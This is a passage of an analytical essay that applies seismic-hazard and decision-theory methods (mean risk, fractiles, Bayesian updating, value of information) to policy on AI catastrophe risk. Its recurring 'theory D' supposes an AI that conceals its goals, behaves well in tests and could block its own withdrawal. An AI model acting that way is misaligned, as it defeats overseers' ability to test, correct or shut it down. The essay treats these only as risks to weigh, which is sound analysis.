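McGuire returned to the subject in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005), a reply to Abrahamson and Bommer written with Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro. The three concluded that if a decision needs a single figure for the hazard, the mean is always preferable to a fractile. According to Mäntyniemi and colleagues, the paper listed cases in which experts would struggle to classify an uncertainty as chance or ignorance, so the median would depend on the experts' judgment. It also pointed out that the mean makes it easier to combine earthquakes with other hazards, such as strong winds.

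McGuire, Cornell and Toro thought engineers who worried about extreme models should remove the implausible ones or give them low weights. They considered it inappropriate to include such models in a study and then choose a fractile that ignores them. Someone who finds theory D far-fetched could cut its weight from 5% to 1% and give the difference to A, which would lower the mean to 1.7%. Nevada later made a similar argument to EPA about pessimistic assumptions at Yucca Mountain. With this approach, the analyst has to defend the new weight openly, whereas the median would not reflect theory D at either weight. But the approach depends on evidence for the weight, and researchers have little evidence on whether a future AI would conceal its goals.

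They also appealed to precedent, noting that the mean agrees with existing safety goals and with cost-benefit analysis. But cost-benefit analysis already compares expected values, so its agreement with the mean is hardly independent support.

The seismologist Roger Musson made a different objection to fractiles the same year. According to Mäntyniemi and colleagues, he argued that a fractile represents a single hazard curve, and that the assumptions behind any one branch are very unlikely to all be true. Designing for that curve would, in his view, mean abandoning probability altogether. In the four-theory example, an official who adopts the 90th fractile of 5% is acting as if theory C were true, though the chance of that is only 10%.

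Musson's point is persuasive against using a fractile as a best estimate, but less so against using one as a bound. In the example, 85% of the weight lies at or below 1% whether or not theory B is true. The mean is open to a similar objection, since no theory in the example gives a risk of 4.9%.

### What the weights have to be

Abrahamson and Bommer read the weights as degrees of confidence in a model. Those who refuse to call the weights probabilities often argue that nobody believes any of the models is exactly true. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that a weight can be the probability that a model is better than the others under consideration, rather than the probability that it is true.

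This keeps the weights usable, but the analyst must now multiply each one by the chance of catastrophe given that the theory is the best of the four, which can differ from the risk the theory itself implies. Suppose theory A is the best of the four, but there is a 2% chance that the truth is an unlisted theory with a risk of 10%. The risk to enter for A is then about 0.3% instead of 0.1%. The median triples, while the mean rises only from 4.9% to 5.0%. The mean would rise much more if the unlisted theory had a much higher risk.

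Marzocchi and Jordan (2017), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis*, use the mean hazard to argue that neither traditional reading of probability is adequate on its own. Strict frequentists treat every probability as a matter of chance, while strict subjectivists treat them all as a matter of knowledge. The subjectivist reading is enough for the argument from expected loss, as long as the decision-maker is willing to bet at the odds the weights imply.

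The need for precise numbers is a harder problem. Zanetti notes that experts often judge models only in qualitative terms, and someone else then converts their judgments into numbers. The conversion is partly arbitrary and can raise or lower the mean. If the weight on theory D could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, with theory A making up the difference, the mean could range from 3.3% to 6.5%. The delay is worthwhile only if the mean is above 4%, so the mean doesn't clearly show whether to delay.

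Using a fractile does not avoid this, because fractiles also depend on precise weights. When D's weight is 3%, theories A and B together have 87% of the weight and the 84th fractile is 1%. When D's weight is 7%, they have 83% and the 84th fractile is 5%, so the decision also changes for officials who use that fractile. Only the median is unchanged, at 0.1%.

### What Jones's averages measure

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies expected-value reasoning to AI, with explicit distributions for the inputs. He starts by comparing AI with the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality of roughly 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high.

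In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The risk that remains after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. The person spends until the welfare lost by giving up a little more consumption equals the value of the extra safety. The baseline counts only the person's own remaining life, not future generations.

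Jones solves the model once with baseline values and then 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges below. Every value within a range is equally likely.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
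| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

At the baseline values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

The simulations give a lower average and a wide spread. Jones also ran them with a modest value placed on future generations and, separately, with a risk of up to 10%.

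| Simulation | Mean share of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ranges | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Some value on future generations | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk between 0% and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the main simulation the median is about 6.4%, judging from Jones's chart, so here the mean and the median both support heavy spending. In a third of the runs, the best choice is to spend nothing, because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), for an article from Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", a conclusion that is safer than any particular percentage.

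The 8.1% is an average of 10 million separate answers, each of which would be right if the inputs were known. According to the argument from expected loss, a government that has to choose before it knows them should average the benefits of each possible budget across the runs and then pick the best budget. Solving Jones's equations in that order, with the risk arriving after the average of 12.5 years, gives roughly 11% of GDP. The result is higher because runs in which spending is useless cannot pull the budget below zero, while runs in which it is valuable count in full.

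Jones varies the inputs to one model, which is narrower than weighing rival theories. The extinction risk is spread evenly between 0% and 2%, so its mean and median are both 1% and the choice between them does not matter. In the four-theory example, it does. With the other inputs at Jones's baseline, the median risk of 0.1% would justify no spending, while the mean risk of 4.9% would justify spending about 32% of GDP a year.

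### Unequal losses, attitudes to risk and other aims

Jones also assumes that the catastrophe is extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises such work for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. The decision-maker needs the mean loss, which equals the mean risk times L only when L is the same in every theory. Suppose the AI in theory D took control but left half of what people value intact. The probability of catastrophe would still be 4.9%, but the expected loss would fall from 4.9% of the total value to 2.9%. Halving that loss would save less than 1.5%, so the delay would not be worthwhile.

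By contrast, the argument still holds for people who are averse to risk. In standard economics, a risk-averse person values extra gains less than equally large losses. This changes how bad a catastrophe is relative to the benefits of AI, but the person still weights the catastrophe by its mean probability. In slides from August 2025, Jones considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Someone with logarithmic utility, a fairly mild form of risk aversion, would accept a 33% chance of extinction. With stronger risk aversion, the limit drops to 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates.

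Two officials could therefore agree on a mean risk of 4.9% and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they value growth and longer lives differently. An upper fractile would not resolve that disagreement. Ambiguity aversion is different, because someone who prefers a known risk of 4.9% to an uncertain one with the same mean rejects the premise that only expected loss counts.

Some decisions also have aims other than minimising expected loss. Scientists need a hazard model's whole distribution to test it, and Marzocchi and colleagues warn that tests based only on the mean can reject reliable models. The National Research Council panel thought experts needed the full range of uncertainty while weighing each other's models, but expected most of that detail to be irrelevant to the final decision-maker. More of that detail would matter if the law required, say, 95% confidence that the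 risk was no more than 1%. In the four-theory example, theories with only 85% of the weight meet that limit, so the system would fail, and an official who knew only the mean could not tell.

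## Repeated exposure, learning and what should be averaged

The argument from expected loss applies to a single event and a decision that the government makes once, on today's evidence. But developers keep releasing new AI systems, researchers keep revising their estimates, and officials can sometimes pay for more research before they decide. In these conditions, the spread between theories affects the best decision, even for officials who care only about expected loss.

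### Averaging rates or cumulative risks

Suppose there are only two theories about the risk from each new generation of AI. Under the safe theory, which has a weight of 90%, the risk is zero. Under the dangerous theory, which has a weight of 10%, every generation has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The mean risk for the next generation is 0.1 × 20%, or 2%.

One way to estimate the risk over 20 generations is to compound the 2% average risk. If the chance of surviving each generation is 98%, the chance of surviving all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of catastrophe. Another way is to calculate the 20-generation risk within each theory and then average the results. That risk is zero under the safe theory and 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%, under the dangerous one. With a 10% weight on the dangerous theory, the average is 9.9%.

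The right answer is 9.9%. There is a 90% chance that no generation poses any danger, so the total can't exceed 10% however many generations there are. Compounding goes wrong because it holds the mean at 2%, when each safe generation is evidence for the safe theory. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the dangerous theory after one safe generation is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 8.2%

and the mean risk for the second generation is a fifth of that, or 1.6%. The table continues the calculation.

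| Generation | Weight on the dangerous theory beforehand | Mean risk for this generation | Total risk so far | Total if the mean stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.87% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.29% | 8.9% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.16% | 0.03% | 9.9% | 33% |

Compounding all 20 falling risks also gives 9.9%, so the method is correct as long as each risk is the mean given survival up to that point. The two totals agree in the first row, as they would for any single decisive event, because there is no earlier survival to learn from.

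The gap is large in the four-theory example too. If each theory's risk applied to every one of 20 generations, compounding the mean of 4.9% would give a 63% chance of catastrophe, while averaging the four cumulative risks gives 18%. Compounding the mean always overstates the risk when theories disagree, because for a given mean rate, more disagreement raises the average chance of surviving a long series.

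All this assumes that the same theory is true throughout. If every generation used a new training method, with its own independent 10% chance of being dangerous, 33% would be correct. Structural engineers have a similar problem. Beck, Bosse and Rodrigues (2022), in *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based engineering*, point out that errors in an engineer's model of a building persist from year to year, whereas engineers usually assume that failures are independent. Earlier work had found the error from assuming independence negligible for small annual rates of collapse, but Beck and colleagues warn that it can be significant over a building's lifetime.

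Survival is also weaker evidence if the danger starts late. Suppose that under the dangerous theory the first ten generations are too weak to do harm and the risk is 20% from the eleventh onward. Ten safe generations are then no evidence against that theory, and the mean risk for the eleventh is still 2%. Under Theory D, an AI hides its goals until it can act on them, so a good record with weak systems should reduce the theory's weight very little.

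### Discount rates and discount factors

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same structure in discounting. Economists use a discount rate to convert future benefits into present values, but nobody knows what the right rate will be in a century or two. Weitzman (1998) argues in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that analysts should average the discount factors (the present value of a future dollar under each rate) rather than the rates themselves.

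Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. With continuous compounding, a dollar due in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%. The average of these two values is 18 cents, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give less than 2 cents. For a dollar due in 300 years, the equivalent rate falls to about 1.2%, and it approaches 1% as the time until payment increases.

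To prove this, Weitzman writes the rate at time t as a weighted average of the possible rates. If each possible rate rⱼ is constant and has probability pⱼ, its weight is

wⱼ(t) = pⱼe^(−rⱼt) ÷ (p₁e^(−r₁t) + … + pₙe^(−rₙt))

The exponential e^(−rt) shrinks fastest when the rate r is high, so the lowest rate eventually has nearly all the weight. If r is a constant rate of catastrophe instead of a discount rate, e^(−rt) is the chance of surviving to time t. The formula is then Bayes' rule for someone who has survived that long, and the lowest rate belongs to the theory that predicts the least risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) makes this connection, noting that Weitzman's setting includes someone unsure of the hazard rate for their own survival.

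When the outcome is money, projects can be ranked by their expected present value or by their expected value at a future date, and the two rules can favour different projects. Freeman (2010) proves that the future-value rule can reject projects that would make people better off, and that averaging present values gives the right answer in Weitzman's setting. The AI case doesn't need that proof, because a chance of survival is already a probability and the law of total probability gives the way to average it.

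The size of the correction depends on how the weight is spread across the possible hazard rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou for a continuous range of rates. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). With a mean of 2% per generation, the chance of catastrophe over 20 generations is 29%, not far below the 33% from compounding the mean. The correction was much larger with two theories because most of the weight was on the theory with no risk.

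### A monthly limit on risk

A current proposal for AI regulation would require this kind of calculation. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy ideas from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each leading company. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and limit the risk to, for example, 1% per company per month.

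In the group's illustration, 18 months of full-speed development carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, which the limit might reduce to around 40%. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk would be about 42%.

But a 1% average can also come from assessors who disagree. Suppose 90% of the weight is on no risk and 10% on a risk of 10% per company per month. Suppose also that whichever theory is true applies to all three companies. The average is again 1%, but the risk over 18 months is only 10%. A regulator who sees only the monthly average can't tell these cases apart.

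The assessors would presumably revise their estimates over time. In the second case, six months without a catastrophe would reduce the average to about 0.16%, and the companies could then take bigger risks without breaking the limit. If they always used the full 1%, the total would climb back to about 42%, because each month's average would already account for survival so far. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk needs a cumulative limit as well as a monthly one.

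*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates "state hazard", which accumulates each month that a model of a given capability is in use, from "step hazard", which comes from each advance to a stronger model. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. In Gan's model, a slowdown makes the world safer only if safety research during the extra months reduces later hazards by more than the extra exposure adds. The four-theory example assumes that this condition is met, since its delay halves the risk under every theory.

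### When the estimate will change

Even a one-off decision can depend on the spread between theories if the mean is likely to change later. According to the National Academies panel, a 1995 paper by the engineer Daniele Veneziano found that a decision should depend only on the present mean if the mean hazard will stay constant over the project's lifetime, for instance because little new evidence is likely to appear, but should otherwise also take account of how the mean might change.

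The panel's example is a plant whose estimated hazard rises above the legal limit after it has been built. The owner must then strengthen the finished structure, which is very expensive. If the estimate falls instead, the owner gains little, because the money has already been spent. A builder who expects large revisions in either direction therefore has a reason to add strength at the start.

The four-theory example can show the size of this effect. Suppose the legal limit on the mean risk is 5%, so a system with a mean of 4.9% just passes. Researchers will soon find out whether wrong goals are common, as they are in theories C and D. There is a 15% chance that they are, in which case the mean will rise to 30%; otherwise it will fall to 0.42%. Adding extra safeguards costs the developer 1 unit now or 10 units later.

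If the developer waits, the expected cost of adding safeguards later is 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 units. Building them in now is cheaper, even though the system meets the limit today and the average of the two possible future means is still 4.9%. If no new evidence were coming, the developer would have no such reason to spend the money. (The comparison ignores any harm in the meantime, which would be another reason to act early.)

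Only the uncertainty that new evidence might resolve matters here. A deep disagreement that nobody will settle during the project's lifetime adds nothing to the case for building in safety now, while a smaller one that a single experiment could settle next year may add a lot. The fractiles of the combined distribution are therefore a poor guide to future revisions, because they show how much the theories differ but not how soon anyone will learn which is true.

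The panel thought that forecasting the revisions explicitly would be too demanding, even for critical facilities. As a rough substitute, it suggested calculating each expert's own mean and reporting how much those means differ. The panel admitted that this assumes new evidence will prove one of the present experts right. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because the next important discovery may be a kind of failure that none of today's experts has considered.

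### Tightening the rules for deployed AI

Developers can add monitoring to an AI system already in use, restrict what it may do or withdraw it. These steps could be the equivalent of strengthening a finished plant, but they are often much easier. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, and AI Futures Project wants companies to do this when they catch a model acting on wrong goals. If withdrawal is quick and cheap, Veneziano's result gives little reason to add costly safeguards in advance.

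A system is harder to withdraw once hospitals or businesses rely on it, and practically impossible to withdraw once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The consequences are then at least as lopsided as they are for a nuclear plant.

Theory D presents a worse problem, because the difficulty of withdrawing an AI may depend heavily on which theory of AI is true, whereas the price of strengthening a nuclear plant doesn't depend on which earthquake model is true. Under theory A, the developer could easily withdraw the system but wouldn't need to, while under theory D the AI might be able to prevent its withdrawal just when that was most urgent. AI Futures Project notes that some clear signs of a takeover might appear only well after governments had lost the power to intervene. Officials who plan to wait for evidence before tightening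 the rules should therefore ask whether they could still tighten them if theory D were true.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model the extreme case, in which nobody can reverse a deployment. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or harmful. The firm and a regulator learn about the danger from scaling up and from waiting. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it either cares too little about the harm or captures too much of the gain.

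In Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the firm itself, then uses that path as a limit on the firm, which changes as evidence arrives. They prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result across the firm's possible preferences and ways of learning. The regulator still decides on averages, because it chooses the path that maximises expected benefit. But it may hold the technology back even when further scaling looks worthwhile on the present mean, because restraint preserves the option to halt if bad news arrives.

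### What it is worth to know which theory is true

Some writers on AI risk urge researchers to find out whether the true risk is low, and we can use the delay decision to estimate what that knowledge would be worth. The government delays if it uses only the mean, because half of the 4.855% risk exceeds the 2% loss from delay by 0.43% of what is at stake. If it could first learn which theory was true, it would delay only if that theory was C or D.

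| Theory | Weight | Gain from delay | Better choice | Weight × gain from the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | −1.95% | Deploy now | 0 |
| B | 30% | −1.5% | Deploy now | 0 |
| C | 10% | +0.5% | Delay | 0.05% |
| D | 5% | +38% | Delay | 1.90% |

The last column adds up to 1.95%. Knowing the true theory therefore raises the expected gain from 0.43% to 1.95%, so the information is worth about 1.5% of everything at stake. All of that value comes from avoiding needless delays under A and B, since the government would have delayed under C and D anyway. If research held up deployment and the delay lost more than 1.5% of everything at stake, the research would not be worth doing for the answer alone.

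No single summary determines this figure. If everyone agreed that the risk was 4.9%, the mean would be the same, but the information would be worth nothing because there would be nothing to find out. Adding the median doesn't solve the problem. If one theory with a weight of 45% and a risk of 10.7% replaced theories B, C and D, the mean and median would stay the same, but the information would be worth only 1.07%. Its value depends on how much weight lies on each side of the 4% risk at which the government would change its mind, and on how bad a mistake would be on each side.

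The value of knowing the true theory also depends on the loss from delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people alive today will die if nothing changes. Bostrom argues that, from their point of view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If the loss from delay were 3% instead of 2%, a government acting on the mean would deploy at once. Knowing the true theory would then be worth more, about 1.85%, because it would prevent a reckless deployment if theory D were true.

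Better evidence can be valuable even when it doesn't identify the true theory. In Gan's model, a regulator promises to limit both monthly risk and delay without knowing how productive safety research will be. In a scenario based on AI Futures Project's judgments, a policy that keeps both promises at a pessimistic level of productivity gives up 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could rely on the scenario's central level of productivity, a policy of the same general type could give up as little as 4.1%.

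The distinction between ignorance and chance doesn't affect the mean. It does matter for research, because a government can pay to reduce ignorance but can't pay to learn the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened. The National Academies panel, despite its doubts about the distinction, accepted that it helps in deciding where further research would be worthwhile. If the difference between C and D depends on accidents in future training runs, no study today can tell which will occur. That doesn't affect the delay decision, since the government would delay under both. But if the difference between D and the other theories also depends on such accidents, research today can't gain most of the 1.5%.

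Even when research can help, answering some questions is worth far more than answering others. A perfect test for theory D alone would be worth 1.47%, almost as much as knowing the whole answer, while one for theory C alone would be worth nothing because the government would delay whatever the result.

A real test for hidden goals would miss some cases, especially if the AI were trying to pass. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm but catches theory D only half the time. A pass would lower the mean to 2.9%, so the government would deploy, and the test would be worth 0.52%. If the test caught theory D less than about 22% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the mean would stay above 4% even after a pass and the government would delay whatever the result.

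## When one unlikely theory supplies most of the mean

In the four-theory example, theory D has 5% of the weight and supplies 82% of the mean. Anyone who accepts the weights should bet against theory D at odds of 19 to 1, yet theory D alone leads the government to accept the delay. This is the main objection to the mean, and it has some force even for people who accept the argument from expected loss.

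### The floor under the mean

The table gives each theory's share of the mean, and what the mean would be if that theory turned out to carry no risk.

| Theory | Share of the weight | Share of the mean | Mean if this theory carried no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 1% | 4.8% |
| B | 30% | 6% | 4.6% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| D | 5% | 82% | 0.9% |

Suppose researchers proved that the risk under theories A, B and C was exactly zero. The mean would still be 4.0%, because theory D contributes that much by itself. In general, for a theory with weight w and risk p,

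mean risk = w × p + (contributions of the other theories) ≥ w × p

since no contribution can be negative. If the theory makes catastrophe nearly certain, p is close to 1 and the floor is roughly the theory's own weight.

Even if the other theories carried no risk, the weight on theory D would have to fall below 1.25% to bring the mean below 1%. If their risks stayed as they are and theory A gained the weight that theory D lost, theory D's weight would have to fall below about 0.18%. At a weight of 1%, theory D still supplies almost half of the mean of 1.7%. The median is 0.1% at all of these weights.

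Much of the reassuring evidence about AI hardly lowers this floor, because an AI that hides its goals would also behave well in most tests. If a good test result is 90% as likely under theory D as under the others, one such result lowers the weight on theory D from 5% to 4.5%. Bringing the weight below 1.25% would take 14 independent results of this kind.

A risk can't exceed 100%, so a theory can't add more than its own weight to the mean. A theory with a weight of one in a million can't supply most of a mean of 4.9%, even if it puts the risk at 100%.

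Real logic trees have milder versions of the same pattern. For the Loviisa plant in Finland, Mäntyniemi and colleagues show that four of the 17 models of how shaking travels contribute heavily to the hazard and three contribute little. Branches in which large earthquakes are relatively common also contribute more than the rest.

### Abrahamson and Bommer's objection

Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer wrote their 2005 paper with Swiss nuclear plants and Yucca Mountain in mind. According to Mäntyniemi and colleagues, Abrahamson and Bommer observed that the mean hazard curve rises above high fractiles when events are rare enough, so engineers who use it must consider very strong shaking. They admitted that this alone was not a valid reason to choose another curve. They argued against the mean on the grounds that it is unstable and that the weights express confidence in models rather than probabilities.

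If the weights are not probabilities, the law of total probability no longer applies. A 5% weight on theory D would mean only that experts have little confidence in it, and multiplying that weight by 80% would not give a probability. A fractile also requires the analyst to add weights from different theories as if they were probabilities, even though it reports only how much of the experts' confidence lies below a given risk. An official who won't call the 5% a probability must still decide how much to spend on protection in case theory D is right, which amounts to choosing odds.

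The claim about instability is easier to check. In *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America*, McGuire asks how much the mean would change if other experts repeated a study with the same information. In the Swiss project that had prompted Abrahamson and Bommer's argument, disagreement among the five ground-motion experts gave the mean a standard deviation of more than 20% for peak acceleration and more than 30% for slower vibrations. Drawing on several studies, McGuire puts the minimum standard deviation at about 25% for shaking with a mean frequency of once in 10,000 years, and 35% for once in a million years. He suggests that smaller changes in the mean can be treated as insignificant.

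The mean becomes less stable as events become rarer, though an error of 35% is small compared with the 49-fold gap between the mean and the median in the four-theory example. However, McGuire's figures are lower bounds, and Livermore's mean for Savannah River changed by far more than 35%.

McGuire also varied the weights. For one earthquake zone near Charleston, he assumed that the largest weight at each fork could be off by at least 0.1, because experts had assigned the weights to about that precision. Theory D's entire weight is half that, at 0.05, or 5%. For ground-motion models, he thought the most representative standard deviation was half of the weight. If theory D's weight had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard deviation of the mean would be about 2 points, or 41% of the mean.

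McGuire has defended the mean since 1993 because it responds to every scenario, including the extreme ones that matter most for rare events. He, Cornell and Toro advise excluding implausible models or giving them less weight, which is right when experts have reasons to call a model implausible. This advice is harder to follow for theory D, which would supply at least a tenth of the mean unless its weight were below about 0.12%. Experts who find it far-fetched would have to say whether they mean one chance in 20 or one in 1,000, and few people can judge such differences reliably.

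Adding a theory can also make research look alarming. An analyst who had considered only theories A, B and C would have a mean of 0.9%, and adding theory D would raise it to 4.9%. Musson argues that new information sometimes lets analysts express an uncertainty that already existed but that they had no way to express before. In that case the earlier 0.9% was too low, and the actual danger has not increased.

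### What the spread of results represents

Marzocchi and colleagues trace the dispute to two incompatible ways of reading a logic tree. Some practitioners treat the mean as the hazard and say the spread around it has no probabilistic meaning. Others describe the hazard by the whole spread. Marzocchi and colleagues prefer the spread because it shows where the true frequency is likely to lie, while the mean will almost never match the correct branch.

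Marzocchi and colleagues propose ensemble modelling, which treats the branches as a sample from a wider range of expert opinion. For a given level of shaking, each branch gives a probability that an earthquake will exceed it. The analyst fits a smooth distribution to these probabilities to represent the epistemic uncertainty. The weights no longer need a strict probabilistic meaning, though they should allow for models that largely duplicate one another. The researchers consider the mean no more legitimate as a single-number summary than the median or the mode.

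This is reasonable if the purpose is to describe a distribution, but not if it is to minimise expected loss.

Ensemble modelling also works poorly with only four theories, because the results then depend more on the shape of the fitted curve than on the theories. Fitting a bell curve to the logarithms of the odds gives a mean of 2.6% and a median of 0.45%, so the government would refuse the delay. The mean falls because the curve puts only about 0.5% of the weight on risks above 50%, while the original table puts 5% there. A beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, keeps the mean at 4.9% when matched to the mean and variance of the four theories, but its median is below one in a billion. Marzocchi and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a distribution from a sample can introduce its own errors, but consider this no more subjective than reading percentiles directly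 from the tree.

Zanetti would do without precise weights. He cites an argument by the philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill that people who struggle to give an exact probability for an event will struggle just as much to give exact weights to rival estimates of it. He notes that the UN's climate panel already reports confidence on a qualitative scale, separate from its probabilities.

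In the approach Zanetti adapts from Hill and Bradley, experts give a series of widening ranges for a probability and rank their confidence in each. For AI, they might have low confidence that the risk is between 0.1% and 1%, medium confidence that it is between 0.1% and 5%, and high confidence only that it is between 0.1% and 80%. How much confidence a decision requires depends on the stakes. An official making decisions about the risk of human extinction would presumably need high confidence, and so would have to consider the whole range up to 80%. Giving up probabilistic weights therefore doesn't necessarily reduce theory D's influence, and could increase it when the stakes are this high.

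### The chance that an argument is wrong

Reducing the mean to a very low level would require a very low risk under every theory with substantial weight. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why calculations alone can rarely justify such figures. When a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and S for the argument being sound. Then

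P(X) = P(X given S) × P(S) + P(X given not S) × P(not S)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. This is a weighted mean of the probabilities under two theories, and the theory that the argument is flawed supplies 99.9% of it with only 0.1% of the weight.

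A flaw rate of one in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, although the arithmetic is simple and a patient's life may depend on it.

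To estimate P(S), Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. If the probabilities are 99%, 95% and 99.9%, the argument has a 94% chance of being sound, and most of the remaining 6% comes from possible flaws in the model.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that calculates a risk of one in a million for a new system. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is the 4.9% from the four-theory example, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000. A second argument for the same conclusion, with an independent 1% chance of being flawed, would reduce the risk to about 1 in 170,000. But both arguments might assume that the AI behaves in tests as it would in use. If there is a 0.5% chance that this assumption is false and both arguments therefore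 fail, the risk rises to about 1 in 4,000.

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for a flawed argument should raise an extremely low estimate, even though the flaw could have overstated the risk, because practically any other value is higher. They add that the adjustment hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. Their result is therefore a strong reason to distrust very small estimates of AI risk, but it does not show that theory D deserves a weight of 5%, or any other particular weight.

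### How much confidence a low mean requires

Software engineers have derived a similar limit from an expert's stated confidence. When Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was being licensed in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that its safety software would fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands. The regulators eventually accepted a figure of one in 1,000. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the weaker one as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when such reasoning is valid.

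Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 and can say nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this, 99% of the weight lies at exactly one in 10,000, and the remaining 1% lies on software that always fails. The mean failure rate is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.01%

which is about a hundred times the figure in which the expert was 99% confident. In general, if the doubt is x and the claimed rate is y, the mean can be as high as x + y − xy. To guarantee a mean of at most one in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in a rate of one in 10,000.

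In the four-theory example, an official might hear only that experts are 85% confident the risk is at most 1%. This is accurate and sounds reassuring, but it omits the risk predicted under the other 15% of the weight. From that statement alone, the mean could be as high as 16%, more than three times its actual value.

Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful without further evidence, but failure-free testing quickly lowers it. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 2,000, the worst-case mean is 1.05% before any tests. After 50 tests without a failure, it is 0.057%, because software that failed most of the time would almost certainly have failed by then.

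More testing brings the bound closer to one in 2,000 but never below it, unless the expert allows some chance that the software is perfect. With a 50% chance of perfection, 1,000 demands without a failure lower the bound to about 0.019%.

These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. Both assumptions are reasonable for software that shuts down a reactor when a sensor crosses a threshold. Under theory D both could be false, and a long run of successful tests could then leave the worst-case mean almost unchanged.

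### Tiny weights and enormous gains

Critics sometimes compare the argument about theory D to "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the comparison does not fit AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. It adds that risk management often involves imprecise and contested probabilities, and that decision-makers must use them whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

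Mean risk is partly protected against such muggings, because no theory can add more than its weight to the mean. That protection disappears when analysts average value instead of risk, since there is no obvious limit to how good or bad an outcome could be.

This situation arises in a dispute about longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. The models that share the other 99% barely affect the result.

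Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to assigning such a credence without substantial evidence. He says anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would assign that scenario a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that most detailed claims about the far future must have very low probabilities because each has countless alternatives. A claim that combines several bold assumptions therefore needs an argument before anyone assigns it even 1%.

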